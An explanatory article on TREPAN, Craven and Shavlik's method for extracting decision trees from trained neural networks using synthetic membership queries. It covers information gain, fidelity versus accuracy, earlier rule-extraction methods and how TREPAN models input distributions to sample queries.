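# TREPAN and the use of synthetic queries to extract decision trees from neural networks

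## Networks, decision trees and the agreement between them

TREPAN is an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, so that people can read the tree in place of the network. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published it in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The algorithm generates synthetic inputs, has the network classify them, and learns the tree from those inputs and the network's original training data. Whether the synthetic inputs make the tree a better copy of the network is an empirical question, and answering it fairly requires a careful definition of "a better copy".

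### What a trained network computes

A classifier takes a list of features and returns a class. Craven and Shavlik used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) data, which cover 303 patients from Cleveland. The data give 13 features for each patient, including age, sex, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, and the task is to predict whether the patient has heart disease. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988) lists 164 patients without the disease and 139 with it, so a classifier that always returns "no disease" is right 54% of the time.

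A neural network does this with layers of simple units. The input units hold the feature values. Each unit in the next layer, called the hidden layer, multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1, typically with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−sum)). An output unit does the same with the hidden units' values, and if the result exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, the network classifies the example as "disease". Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the known classes of the training examples.

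All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but it explains very little. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) first attributes this to the number of parameters. His heart-disease networks had about 267 weights and biases on average, and his networks for recognising protein-coding DNA had 2,641. Hidden units also combine features in nonlinear ways. A rise in cholesterol may raise the output for one patient and lower it for another, depending on the other features, so nobody can read off the effect of cholesterol from any single weight. Studying the hidden units one at a time does not help much either, because a concept that a cardiologist would recognise may correspond to a pattern across many units, each of which also contributes to other patterns.

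One could avoid the trouble by training a readable model in the first place, but that would sacrifice accuracy. On patients held out of training, Craven and Shavlik's networks were right 84.5% of the time, while trees from C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, were right 71.0% of the time. Someone who wants the network's accuracy but also wants to check its reasoning before relying on it in a clinic has reason to build a *surrogate tree*, a decision tree that imitates the trained model. Such checking can reveal problems. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a tree from a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk, and the tree revealed a causal issue that a physician then validated. The practice continues under slightly different names. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial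 Optimization* (2026) calls the opaque model the "teacher" and counts TREPAN among the early extraction methods.

### How a tree learner grows a tree

A decision tree is a flow chart. An input starts at the top node, called the root, where a test such as "is cholesterol above 200?" determines which branch it follows. It goes through more tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives its class.

Two influential programs learn such trees from examples: CART, which came from statistics in 1984, and C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993 as the successor to his ID3. They differ in details, but both start with all the training examples at the root, try the candidate tests, keep the one that best separates the classes, and divide the examples by its outcome. They then repeat these steps in each branch, using only the examples that reached it.

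"Best" needs a measure, and Quinlan's is information gain. For a set S of examples in which a share pⱼ belongs to class j, define

info(S) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

This is the average number of bits it takes to state the class of an example from S. It is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 1 when two classes are equally common. If a test T divides S into subsets S₁, …, Sₙ, then

gain(T) = info(S) − Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) · info(Sᵢ)

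or in words, the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty left after it.

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, illustrates the formula with 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unnamed activity and five not. Before any test,

info(S) = −(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits

Outlook splits the mornings into three groups. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. All four overcast mornings are suitable, which leaves none. Three of the five rainy mornings are suitable, which again leaves 0.971 bits. The weighted average is (5/14)(0.971) + (4/14)(0) + (5/14)(0.971) = 0.694 bits, so the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so outlook becomes the root. The overcast branch is already a leaf. Humidity separates the classes perfectly among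 the sunny mornings, and wind does so among the rainy ones, which completes the tree.

For a numerical feature, C4.5 tries thresholds at the values that occur in the examples at the node. By default, it ranks tests by gain ratio, a variant of information gain. It stops splitting when all the examples at a node share a class, or when no test would send a minimum number of examples down each of at least two branches. The resulting tree tends to overfit the training data, so C4.5 then prunes it. It replaces a subtree with a leaf, or with one of its branches, if the error rate on the training examples stays within a confidence interval around the original rate.

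### Why the lower nodes are unreliable

Each split divides the examples and no new ones are added, so tests lower in the tree are chosen from fewer examples. Even Quinlan's list of Saturday mornings shows the effect. Suppose the eleventh morning (sunny, mild, windy, normal humidity) had been labelled unsuitable instead of suitable. Outlook would still easily be the best test at the root. But the sunny branch contains only five mornings, and the one changed label would make temperature the first test there instead of humidity, with a gain of 0.722 bits against 0.322.

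With real data sets, nodes quickly run short of examples as the tree gets deeper. Craven and Shavlik evaluated their method by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the 303 heart patients into ten parts and holding out each in turn while training on the other nine, about 273 patients. If every split were even, a node one level below the root would have about 137 patients, and nodes at the next three levels would have about 68, 34 and 17. The 32 nodes at depth five would have about 8.5 each. Actual splits are uneven, so some of those nodes would have fewer.

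Eight patients are too few to reliably distinguish a good test from a lucky one. If a node holds four ill patients and four healthy ones, a feature that is pure noise, such as a coin toss for each patient, separates the two groups perfectly with probability 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128. With thirteen such features, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%, and a learner that uses information gain would give that feature the highest possible score. At the root, with 273 patients, the chance of this happening is negligible.

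Pruning deals with this only by removing the doubtful parts of the tree, without adding evidence about what belongs there. When the aim is to copy a network, one might also replace the true classes of the training patients with the network's predictions. This removes the noise in the labels, since the network always gives the same output for the same input, but there are still only 273 patients to train on.

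### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two ways to grade a surrogate tree. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the tree gives the true class. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same class as the network, whether or not the network is right. The two can come far apart, as with these ten invented patients (D for disease, H for healthy):

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
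|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | D | D | D | H | H | H | D | D | H | H | | |
| Network | D | D | D | H | H | H | H | H | D | D | 60% | |
| Tree A | H | D | D | H | H | H | H | H | D | D | 50% | 90% |
| Tree B | H | D | D | H | H | H | D | D | H | H | 90% | 50% |

Tree B diagnoses much more accurately, but it would mislead anyone who used it to learn how the network behaves. Tree A repeats all four of the network's mistakes, as a copy should. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) likewise argues that, for attackers who copy a commercial model by querying it, accuracy and fidelity conflict unless the model is perfect.

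In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear copy matched the network with an R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for) of 0.92. Against the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67, below both the network (0.87) and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data (0.78). The copy missed the small part of the network's behaviour that gave the network its advantage.

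When the network is good and the tree copies it closely, the tree's agreement with the network and its accuracy tend to rise and fall together. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the TREPAN trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of held-out patients and classified 81.8% correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever tree and network disagree. The 5.9% of patients on whom they disagreed must therefore consist of about 4.3% where the network was right and 1.6% where the tree was. The trees were slightly less accurate than the networks but much more accurate than C4.5, which scored 71.0%.

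Fidelity is not a property of the tree and the network alone. Formally it is a probability,

fidelity = Pr[tree(x) = network(x)], with x drawn from a distribution D

and someone has to choose D. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network throughout one corner of the feature space and nowhere else. If 2% of real patients fall in that corner, fidelity on real patients is 98%. If the corner makes up 30% of the space by volume, fidelity on uniformly random inputs is 70%. Neither number is wrong, but a fidelity figure without its distribution is close to meaningless, and a figure from one hospital need not hold for inputs from a different source.

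Average agreement can also hide poor agreement where it matters. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) studied local surrogates, simple models that imitate a network only near one input. Burger chose 50 points near a network's decision boundary, scattered test inputs around each, and compared the surrogate's probabilities with the network's. The mean squared difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094, about twice as much, within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen point. Only about 4% of the test inputs fall that close, so they barely affect the overall average.

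### The network as a source of labels

A hospital has to examine someone to get another labelled heart patient. A tree extractor can get another labelled example by running the network on thirteen values, which need not come from a real patient. Because the extractor's task is to copy the network, the network's answer is the correct label by definition. The extractor can therefore reduce the shortage of examples at depth five, unlike an ordinary tree learner.

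Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, had already analysed learners that query an *oracle*, a source that always answers correctly. In a *membership query*, the learner submits one complete case and is told whether it belongs to the concept. For example, to learn when one poker hand beats another, it might submit a pair of twos against a pair of jacks and get the answer no. Angluin was concerned that such queries could be difficult with human oracles. A radiologist could classify synthetic X-rays, but a program might struggle to produce X-rays that showed only the features relevant to its query. This difficulty disappears when the oracle is a network and each case is a short list of numbers, and the learner can submit as many queries as it needs.

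Since the network can label any input, the remaining question is which inputs to submit. Submitting all of them is feasible only in toy problems. Quinlan's scheme allows just 36 possible Saturday mornings, but one of Craven and Shavlik's other tasks uses stretches of DNA 57 letters long, of which there are 4⁵⁷, about 2 × 10³⁴. Careless sampling produces impossible inputs. When Burger generated synthetic people by adding random noise to five numerical features in census records, 72.86% of them broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.20%. A network will still classify such people, and a tree that learns from them uses some of its few nodes to describe how the network treats cases that cannot occur.

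Craven considered two ways of sampling synthetic queries reasonable. Sampling uniformly over the whole feature space suits someone who wants the tree to be equally faithful to the network everywhere. But he doubted that a tree small enough to read could be that faithful in most real problems, and he preferred to sample where real cases are likely to fall and accept lower fidelity elsewhere. TREPAN uses this second method. Before choosing a test at a node, it draws enough of these inputs to bring the number of examples there up to a fixed minimum.

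## Rule extraction treated as learning from queries, 1994

Before TREPAN, researchers who wanted a readable version of a network mostly used search to extract if-then rules from it. In 1994 Craven and Shavlik instead treated the task as a learning problem, with the network as the oracle. TREPAN keeps that idea but changes the kind of query and the kind of description it produces.

### What an extracted rule claims

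A rule lists conditions under which a network always gives a certain class. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, illustrate this with a single unit that has five yes-or-no inputs. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The unit outputs "yes" if the weights of the inputs that are on, plus the bias, come to more than zero. Three rules describe it completely:

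- yes if x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- yes if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- yes if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

These rules are conjunctive, meaning that all their conditions must hold. One rule requires x₁ and x₂ to be on and x₅ to be off. The total is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the two free inputs can raise it by up to 4 but cannot lower it, so the output is always "yes". The rule is also as general as it can be. Without the condition on x₅, for example, the total could range from −3 to 5, and some of the inputs covered would get a "no".

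Rules like these can describe any network exactly if its features take finitely many values, but this may require a great many rules.

### Searching for rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe the standard search, which they call SUBSET. SUBSET resembles earlier methods by Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991). For each unit, it looks for sets of incoming links that guarantee the unit switches on, whatever the other links carry. It tries single links, then pairs, then triples, and so on.

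Their example is a unit A with four inputs. B, C and D have equal positive weights, and E has a negative weight of the same size. Suppose the weights are 2 and −2 and the unit switches on when the total exceeds 3. No single condition or pair of conditions is enough. With B and C on, for example, the total is 4, but E could reduce it to 2. Each of the four triples works (B, C and D; B, C and not E; B, D and not E; C, D and not E), and so does the full set of four conditions. The search therefore tries 15 combinations, finds five rules and discards the longest as redundant. A single m-of-n rule, with m = 3 and n = 4, can replace the remaining four: A is on if at least three of B, C, D and not-E hold.

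With four inputs none of this matters much. But consider larger units of the same kind, which switch on when more than half of n equally weighted conditions hold:

| Conditions | Combinations to try | Conjunctive rules needed | m-of-n rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 210 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 167,960 | 1 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 145,422,675 | 1 |

There are only 2ⁿ − 1 combinations because the sign of each weight determines whether an input raises or lowers the unit's activation. A search that describes the whole network directly in terms of its inputs can't use these signs, so each feature can appear in a rule as "on", as "off" or not at all. This gives 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

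Every practical version of the search therefore restricted what it considered. Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. Towell and Shavlik objected that some problems need long rules. In one of their two molecular biology problems, the smallest safe limit could still have required more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead, and SUBSET still produced about 300 rules for each problem. Matching the network more closely would generally have required many more.

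Saito and Nakano also saved effort by testing each candidate rule with only two queries, which made the test less reliable. They first switched on the inputs that the rule required to be on, set all the others to 0, and checked that the network gave the right class. Then they switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off, and accepted the rule if the class changed. But suppose the network outputs "yes" only when x₁ is on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all off, and the search allows at most two "off" conditions. The candidate "x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃" passes both checks because x₄ is 0 each time, but it is wrong for every input it covers in which x₄ is on.

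Towell and Shavlik's remedy, MofN, searches directly for m-of-n rules. It sorts a unit's links into groups with similar weights, sets each link's weight to its group's average, and removes groups that do not affect whether the unit switches on. It then retrains the biases, writes out each unit as a rule and simplifies the result. Because links in a group share the same weight, the method only has to consider how many of them are on. The extracted rules came close to the networks' accuracy on both molecular biology problems. However, Towell and Shavlik had built these networks from hand-written rules, which is why the weights already fell into loose groups.

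### Reading the weights or only querying the network

SUBSET and MofN describe each hidden unit separately and then combine the descriptions. Craven and Shavlik call such methods "local" and use "global" for methods that relate the inputs directly to the output class. In their taxonomy, Andrews and colleagues similarly distinguish "decompositional" methods, which extract rules unit by unit, from "pedagogical" ones, which treat the network as a whole. Duch's lecture notes, *Understanding the data*, list the same distinction under "translucency".

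Craven had several objections to the unit-by-unit approach. It assumes that every unit is either on or off, but trained hidden units often take intermediate values. It also assumes that each hidden unit represents something meaningful by itself, so that a rule about it is worth reading. And the rule set tends to grow with the number of hidden units, even when a larger network computes nothing more complicated than a smaller one.

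The most important property of a method for copying an arbitrary model is whether it needs access to the model's weights. Even a method that describes the whole network may need them. A method that only submits inputs and records the classes works equally well on a network, a committee of networks or any other classifier.

### The 1994 method

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed learning rules from examples and queries instead of searching for them. Their version for conjunctive rules uses two oracles, as *RGANN* (2010) also notes. One supplies examples, and the other answers *subset queries*, which Angluin had defined alongside membership queries. Given a region of the input space and a class, the second oracle reports whether every input in the region belongs to that class. Because a rule describes a region, a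 subset query tests whether a rule is valid.

The procedure is short:

1. Take an example and have the network classify it.
2. If an existing rule for that class already covers the example, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, turn the example into a rule that lists all its feature values as conditions. This rule covers only the example itself, so it must be valid.
4. Try to drop each condition in turn. If a subset query confirms that the shorter rule is still valid, keep the shorter rule; otherwise, put the condition back.
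5. Add the result to the rule set, and continue until a stopping criterion is met.

Suppose the first example for the five-input unit has x₁, x₂ and x₃ on and the other two inputs off. The total is 5, so the class is "yes", and the initial rule is "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅". Dropping x₁ fails, because the total could then be 4 + 4 − 9 = −1. Dropping x₂ succeeds, because the total would still be 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. With x₂ gone, x₃ must stay, because dropping it too could bring the total down to −3. The condition on x₄ is dropped because its weight is 0, and the condition on x₅ stays. This leaves "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅", one of the three correct rules.

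Finding the first rule takes five subset queries, one for each condition. Two more suitable examples yield the other two rules, for 15 queries in all. A search could in principle consider 3⁵ = 243 conjunctive rules.

The resulting rule depends on the order in which the procedure tries to drop conditions. If it had tried to drop "not x₅" first, the same example would have produced "x₁ and x₂ and x₃". The choice of examples also matters. If the first two examples give the rules that contain "not x₅", only inputs with x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ all on can reveal the missing rule. Uniform random sampling produces such an input once in 16 draws on average, and the chance can be far smaller for a network with dozens of features.

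Craven and Shavlik's experiments showed that their method found rules more efficiently than conventional search-based approaches, but it does not shorten the rule set. The unit with 20 equal conditions still needs 167,960 conjunctive rules. At 20 queries each, these would take about 3.4 million queries, more than the roughly one million combinations that a search of that unit would try. The method saves effort when a few general rules cover most of the inputs. Craven and Shavlik also gave an algorithm for m-of-n rules, which handles units like the one with 20 conditions much better. In his 1996 thesis, Craven cited the 1994 paper among the evidence that conjunctive descriptions of networks are often too large to understand.

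### Why subset queries are hard to answer

The method depends entirely on the subset oracle, which is trivial to build for a single unit. The oracle sets each free input to the value that least favors the class, as determined by the sign of its weight, and sums the weighted inputs. If the unit still predicts the class in this worst case, it will do so for every other setting of the free inputs.

The shortcut fails when the network has a hidden layer, because the same input may increase the activation of one hidden unit that favours the class and another that counts against it. The input's worst value then depends on the values of the other inputs. Trying every combination of the free inputs is feasible only for very small problems.

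One way round this is to work with ranges. Gallant (1993) fixed the inputs named in a rule, let the others vary over their full range, and calculated the range of possible values for each unit in the next layer, and so on up to the output. If the whole output range lies on the side of the threshold that matches the rule's conclusion, the rule is valid. The method never accepts an invalid rule but can reject valid ones. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units with the values x and 1 − x (ignoring the logistic function for simplicity). The output unit adds the two and gives "yes" if the sum exceeds 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the rule "always yes" is valid. But each hidden unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Gallant's method treats the two separately, so it puts the sum between 0 and 2 and cannot confirm the rule.

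Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced *validity interval analysis*, which also works backwards. To test a rule, it assumes that some input in the rule's region gets the opposite class and looks for a contradiction. It attaches an interval to every unit and repeatedly narrows the intervals, using linear programming to find the smallest and largest values each unit can take under the constraints from the neighbouring layer. If no possible values remain, the assumption was false and the rule is proved.

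If the sum of the hidden units in the small network were at most 0.5, neither unit could exceed 0.5. Then x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x ≤ 0.5, so x = 0.5. But both hidden units would then equal 0.5 and their sum would be 1, a contradiction. This proves the rule that Gallant's method could not confirm.

Thrun's method still misses some valid rules because it treats the layers one at a time. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and three hidden units with the values x₁, x₂ and 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its output is half the first hidden unit plus half the second plus the third. This again always comes to 1. Assuming that the output is at most 0.5 limits the third hidden unit to at most 0.5, but each input can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the narrowing stops without a contradiction. The intervals do not record that the third hidden unit is low only when the other two are high.

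When validity interval analysis fails to confirm a rule, the rule may be false or merely unproved. The 1994 procedure puts a condition back whenever the oracle does not confirm the shorter rule, so if the oracle fails to confirm some true rules, the procedure keeps conditions it could have dropped. Each rule then covers fewer cases, and more rules are needed. Thrun noted that Craven and Shavlik's more efficient search could be combined with his analysis.

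Thrun tested the analysis with his own search, on a network that modelled a five-joint robot arm, to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. He picked random positions that no earlier rule covered and widened each into the largest region he could confirm. Some of the rules were very general. One had only two conditions and covered 17.1% of all joint positions by volume. But the first 100 rules together covered 47.8% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 only 84.4%. (Thrun also states that 11 rules are enough to cover more than half the space, which does not fit these figures.) The later rules covered small regions near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Since that boundary is curved and each rule describes a box, no finite number of rules could have covered everything. Duch concludes that the method yields many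 rules that are too specific.

### From subset queries to membership queries

TREPAN uses membership queries instead of subset queries, and Craven gave three reasons for the change. Membership queries are simpler and take less computation, since answering one only requires running the network once. They work with almost any learned model, whereas a subset oracle has to be designed around the model's inner workings. The available methods of answering subset queries, including validity interval analysis, might confirm only overly specific rules.

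The generality makes the results less certain. A confirmed subset query proves that every input in a region belongs to the same class, whereas a thousand membership queries that all return the same class are only strong evidence of this. They justify 99% confidence that less than about 0.5% of the region belongs to another class, because 0.995 to the power of 1,000 is below 0.01. That 0.5%, like any fidelity figure, holds only for the distribution from which the queries were drawn.

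### From rules to trees

A decision tree converts easily into rules, since each path from root to leaf is a conjunction of test outcomes. Craven still saw two advantages in extracting a tree.

An extractor can control the size of its tree by starting with a single node, which gives every input the same class, and refining it step by step. Each step makes the tree larger and, if the test is well chosen, more faithful to the network, so the user can stop while the tree is still readable. Craven found that none of the earlier rule extractors let users control this trade-off between size and faithfulness.

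The other was that a tree covers the whole input space, even when it has only one node. A growing set of rules has gaps, and in methods that generalise from individual examples, such as Thrun's and Saito and Nakano's, those gaps become harder to find as the rules accumulate. In Thrun's experiment, 15.6% of the joint space still had no rule after 10,000 attempts. Since a tree leaves no inputs uncovered, the extractor instead has to find the leaves where the tree and the network disagree too often, which it can estimate by sending more inputs to each leaf and comparing the answers.

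## How TREPAN models the inputs and draws its queries, 1995 to 1996

At each node, TREPAN adds synthetic inputs, which Craven called *query instances*, until the node has a minimum number of inputs. Craven and Shavlik set this minimum to 1,000 in their conference paper, and Craven raised it to 10,000 for the experiments in his thesis. With 273 heart patients in the training data, about 9,700 of the 10,000 inputs at the root are synthetic, and the proportion rises at lower nodes. Almost everything the tree learns about the network therefore depends on how TREPAN generates these inputs.

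### Sampling where cases are likely

A readable tree has room for only a few tests, and Craven's preference for realistic inputs over uniformly random ones affects where they go. Suppose that 95% of real patients fall in 10% of the feature space, and the tree has room for one more test. The test would remove disagreements between the tree and the network on 10% of inputs if placed in this crowded region, or on 40% of inputs if placed in the rest of the space. On real patients, the first option would raise fidelity by 9.5 percentage points and the second by 2. On uniformly random inputs, the gains would be 1 point and 36 points. An extractor that samples uniformly would therefore choose the second option, and a doctor using the tree would hardly notice the improvement.

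Craven saw two ways to get realistic inputs without having to model them. One is to collect real, unlabelled cases and have the network label them. Biologists, for example, have many more DNA sequences than they have characterised, and a robot can save its sensor readings as it moves. The other is to use a simulator, which exists for some control problems, such as running a group of elevators.

Real cases also have a theoretical advantage. The standard theory of learning from random examples, called probably approximately correct learning, guarantees low error only on the distribution that supplied the examples. Craven acknowledged that these guarantees do not hold when TREPAN samples from an estimate of that distribution, though he considered the estimate a reasonable heuristic. A large enough set of real, unlabelled cases would meet the requirement, but the lower parts of a tree can require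 a very large set. If 1% of cases reach a node, a million cases are needed to supply it with 10,000.

### One distribution for each feature

By default, TREPAN estimates an *input model* from the training data and draws query instances from it. The model consists of each feature's *marginal distribution*, which is its distribution without regard to the other features.

For a discrete feature, TREPAN counts how often each value occurs in the training data. If 91 of 273 patients have a certain type of chest pain, that type has a probability of one third. A value that never occurs has a probability of zero, so it never appears in a query.

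For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses a *kernel density estimate*. It places a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves. With m training examples that have the values μ₁, …, μₘ, the density is

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ [1/(σ√(2π))] · e^(−(x − μⱼ)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/√m

where σ is the width of each curve. Craven's thesis prints a slightly different exponent, −((x − μⱼ)/(2σ))², which equals −(x − μⱼ)²/(4σ²). This is not the exponent of a normalised Gaussian, and the total area under the density would be √2, about 1.41, instead of 1. It is probably a misprint. Craven cites John and Langley (2013), in *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, and they give the correct formula with the same rule for the width. If TREPAN's code did use the printed exponent, its curves would be 41% wider than intended.

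The width for m examples is 1/√m, which is 0.24 for 17 examples, 0.061 for 273 and 0.01 for 10,000. Shrinking the width this way makes the estimate consistent, meaning it converges to the true density as the training set grows without limit. John and Langley list the conditions for consistency: the curve must be a proper density with total area 1, the width must shrink to zero, and the number of examples times the width must grow without limit. The last condition holds because m × 1/√m = √m.

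Consistency does not guarantee a good estimate from 273 patients, however. The rule also ignores the units of the feature. Hörmann and Leydold (2000), in *Automatic Random Variate Generation for Simulation Input*, recommend a rule from the statistician Bernard Silverman that adapts to the spread of the data. For Gaussian curves it is

width = 1.06 · min(s, R/1.34) · n^(−1/5)

where n is the number of examples, s is their standard deviation and R is the range covered by the middle half of the values. For a roughly normal feature that runs from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, Silverman's rule gives a width of 0.069 with 273 patients, close to TREPAN's 0.061. For cholesterol in mg/dl with a standard deviation of 50, it gives about 17, but TREPAN's width is still 0.061. The bell curves would then be so narrow that the model would simply repeat the observed cholesterol values. Rescaling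 the features first avoids this problem.

John and Langley tested kernel estimates of this width in a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. Replacing a single Gaussian per feature with a kernel estimate raised accuracy from 42.9% to 66.2% on a data set about types of glass, but lowered it from 83.3% to 80.0% on the Cleveland heart data. The heart result is a reason not to assume that the more flexible estimate is always better, although classifying patients is a different task from generating them.

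A program can draw a value from a kernel density estimate without computing the density. Hörmann and Leydold explain that it can pick one of the observed values at random and add Gaussian noise of the chosen width. When tests higher in the tree restrict a feature to a range, TREPAN uses an adapted version of this method that returns only values in that range. The basic method can produce impossible values. For example, if a feature is never negative but is zero for many patients, half of the draws that start from a zero will be negative. Hörmann and Leydold suggest dropping the minus sign.

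The more serious weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature separately. For a hypothetical clinic with 137 men and 136 women, 12 of them pregnant, the model would give "male" a probability of 50.2% and "pregnant" 4.4%. It would therefore produce a pregnant man in 2.2% of draws, and about half of the pregnant patients it generated would be men. Hörmann and Leydold call overlooking such dependencies one of the most common errors in modelling the inputs to a simulation.

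They also describe a method that would preserve the dependencies between features by picking a whole training example and adding noise to all its features at once. But estimating a distribution over many features well requires very large samples. The method would also work poorly at the lower nodes of a tree, because at a node that only eight patients reach, it would produce thousands of near copies of those eight.

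### Refitting the model lower in the tree

Craven partly solved this problem by re-estimating the marginal distributions as the tree grows, a step the conference paper does not mention. In his thesis version, TREPAN can build a *local model* for a node from only the training examples that reach it. A *global model* uses all the training examples and serves the whole tree.

If the tree tests for sex, the local model on the male side contains no pregnancies and so never generates a pregnant man. A local model captures how the other features depend on the tests above the node, but not how untested features depend on each other. At a node below only a cholesterol test, TREPAN still draws sex and pregnancy independently. Even for a tested feature, the model captures the dependence only coarsely. Below the test "is age above 60?", it draws blood pressure from the same distribution for a 61-year-old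 as for an 85-year-old, the one typical of patients over 60.

Local models have the drawback of relying on fewer examples, so TREPAN uses statistical tests to decide when to use one. For each feature that no test above the node has constrained, it compares the training examples at the node with those at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. If at least one feature differs significantly, TREPAN adopts the local model. Otherwise, it keeps the ancestor's model.

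For discrete features it uses a chi-squared test. Let A and B be the numbers of examples at the node and at the ancestor, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers that have the i-th value of the feature. The test statistic is

χ² = Σᵢ (√(B/A) · aᵢ − √(A/B) · bᵢ)² / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

which is zero when every value is equally common in both groups and grows as the proportions diverge. For continuous features it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test compares, for every possible threshold, the share of each group that lies below it, and takes the largest difference.

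If TREPAN tested 12 features with a 10% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be far above 10%. To limit this, it applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level, α, by the number of tests, n. (The thesis prints the division upside down, as n/α.) Craven set the overall level at 0.10 rather than the usual 0.05 because the correction is conservative. With 12 features, each test must meet a level of 0.10/12, or about 0.0083.

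This can be a high bar. Suppose that the invented clinic records 13 features for each patient and that the root of the tree tests for sex. On the male side, there are 137 patients and no pregnancies, compared with 12 pregnancies among the 273 patients at the root. The two terms of the chi-squared statistic are

- pregnant: (0 − 0.708 × 12)² / 12 = 6.02
- not pregnant: (1.412 × 137 − 0.708 × 261)² / 398 = 0.18

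which add up to 6.20. With two degrees of freedom, the number Craven specifies for a two-valued feature, the p-value is 0.045. This is not below 0.0083, so the difference in pregnancies does not justify a local model. Unless another feature differs enough, TREPAN keeps the root's model, and about 430 of the 9,863 synthetic men at this node will be pregnant.

Part of the reason is that both tests assume independent samples, but the men are also among the 273 patients at the root. This overlap makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Comparing the men with the women would give a statistic of 12.6 and a p-value of 0.0018, low enough for TREPAN to adopt the local model.

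The test is similarly strict for continuous features. With 137 patients at the node and 273 at the ancestor, the shares of patients below some threshold must differ by about 17 percentage points to reach the 0.0083 level. With only 17 patients at the node, they must differ by about 40 points. Craven intended the test to favour the ancestor's model when a node has little data, because that model is based on more examples. This strictness may help explain why local models barely affected fidelity in his experiments.

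### From a place in the tree to a query

Two routines use the input model to generate labelled examples. The simpler one, DrawSample, takes the constraints that an input must satisfy to reach the node, the number of inputs required, and the input model. For each required input, it calls the second routine, DrawInstance, to generate the input, gets its class from the network, and adds the labelled input to the sample.

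At each node, TREPAN generates only enough queries to make up the difference between the node's minimum and the number of training examples that already reach it. In Craven's protein-coding task, well over 10,000 training examples reach the root, so TREPAN generates none there. A node gets a fresh set of query instances instead of inheriting its parent's. In his main experiments, Craven limited trees to 31 internal nodes, which makes 63 nodes in all with two branches per test. Growing a tree of that size could take around 630,000 queries, plus those that TREPAN uses to decide when to stop splitting a node.

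DrawInstance must generate an input that would reach the node. This is straightforward if every test on the path concerns a single feature. To satisfy "age above 60", the routine removes the part of the age distribution up to 60 and rescales the rest so its total probability is 1. To satisfy "colour is not red", it removes red and rescales the probabilities of the other colours.

But TREPAN also uses *m-of-n tests*. Like an m-of-n rule, such a test does not determine which of its conditions hold, so DrawInstance has to choose. Its twelve printed lines amount to the following procedure:

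1. For each feature, collect the constraints that single-feature tests on the path impose. Craven calls these hard constraints. Restrict the feature's distribution to the values they allow (lines 1–3).
2. Take the m-of-n tests on the path one at a time, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the hard constraints guarantee the required outcome (lines 4–5).
3. Calculate the probability of each condition in the test under the current distributions. Divide each probability by the sum of them all (lines 6–7).
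4. Choose one condition at random, using the results as the probabilities (line 8).
5. Add the chosen condition to the hard constraints and restrict its feature's distribution accordingly (lines 9–10).
6. When every m-of-n test has the required outcome, draw a value for each feature from its current distribution (lines 11–12).

If the path follows the failing branch of an m-of-n test, DrawInstance uses the opposites of the conditions. An input fails the test when at least n − m + 1 conditions are false, so it fails a 2-of-3 test when at least two are false.

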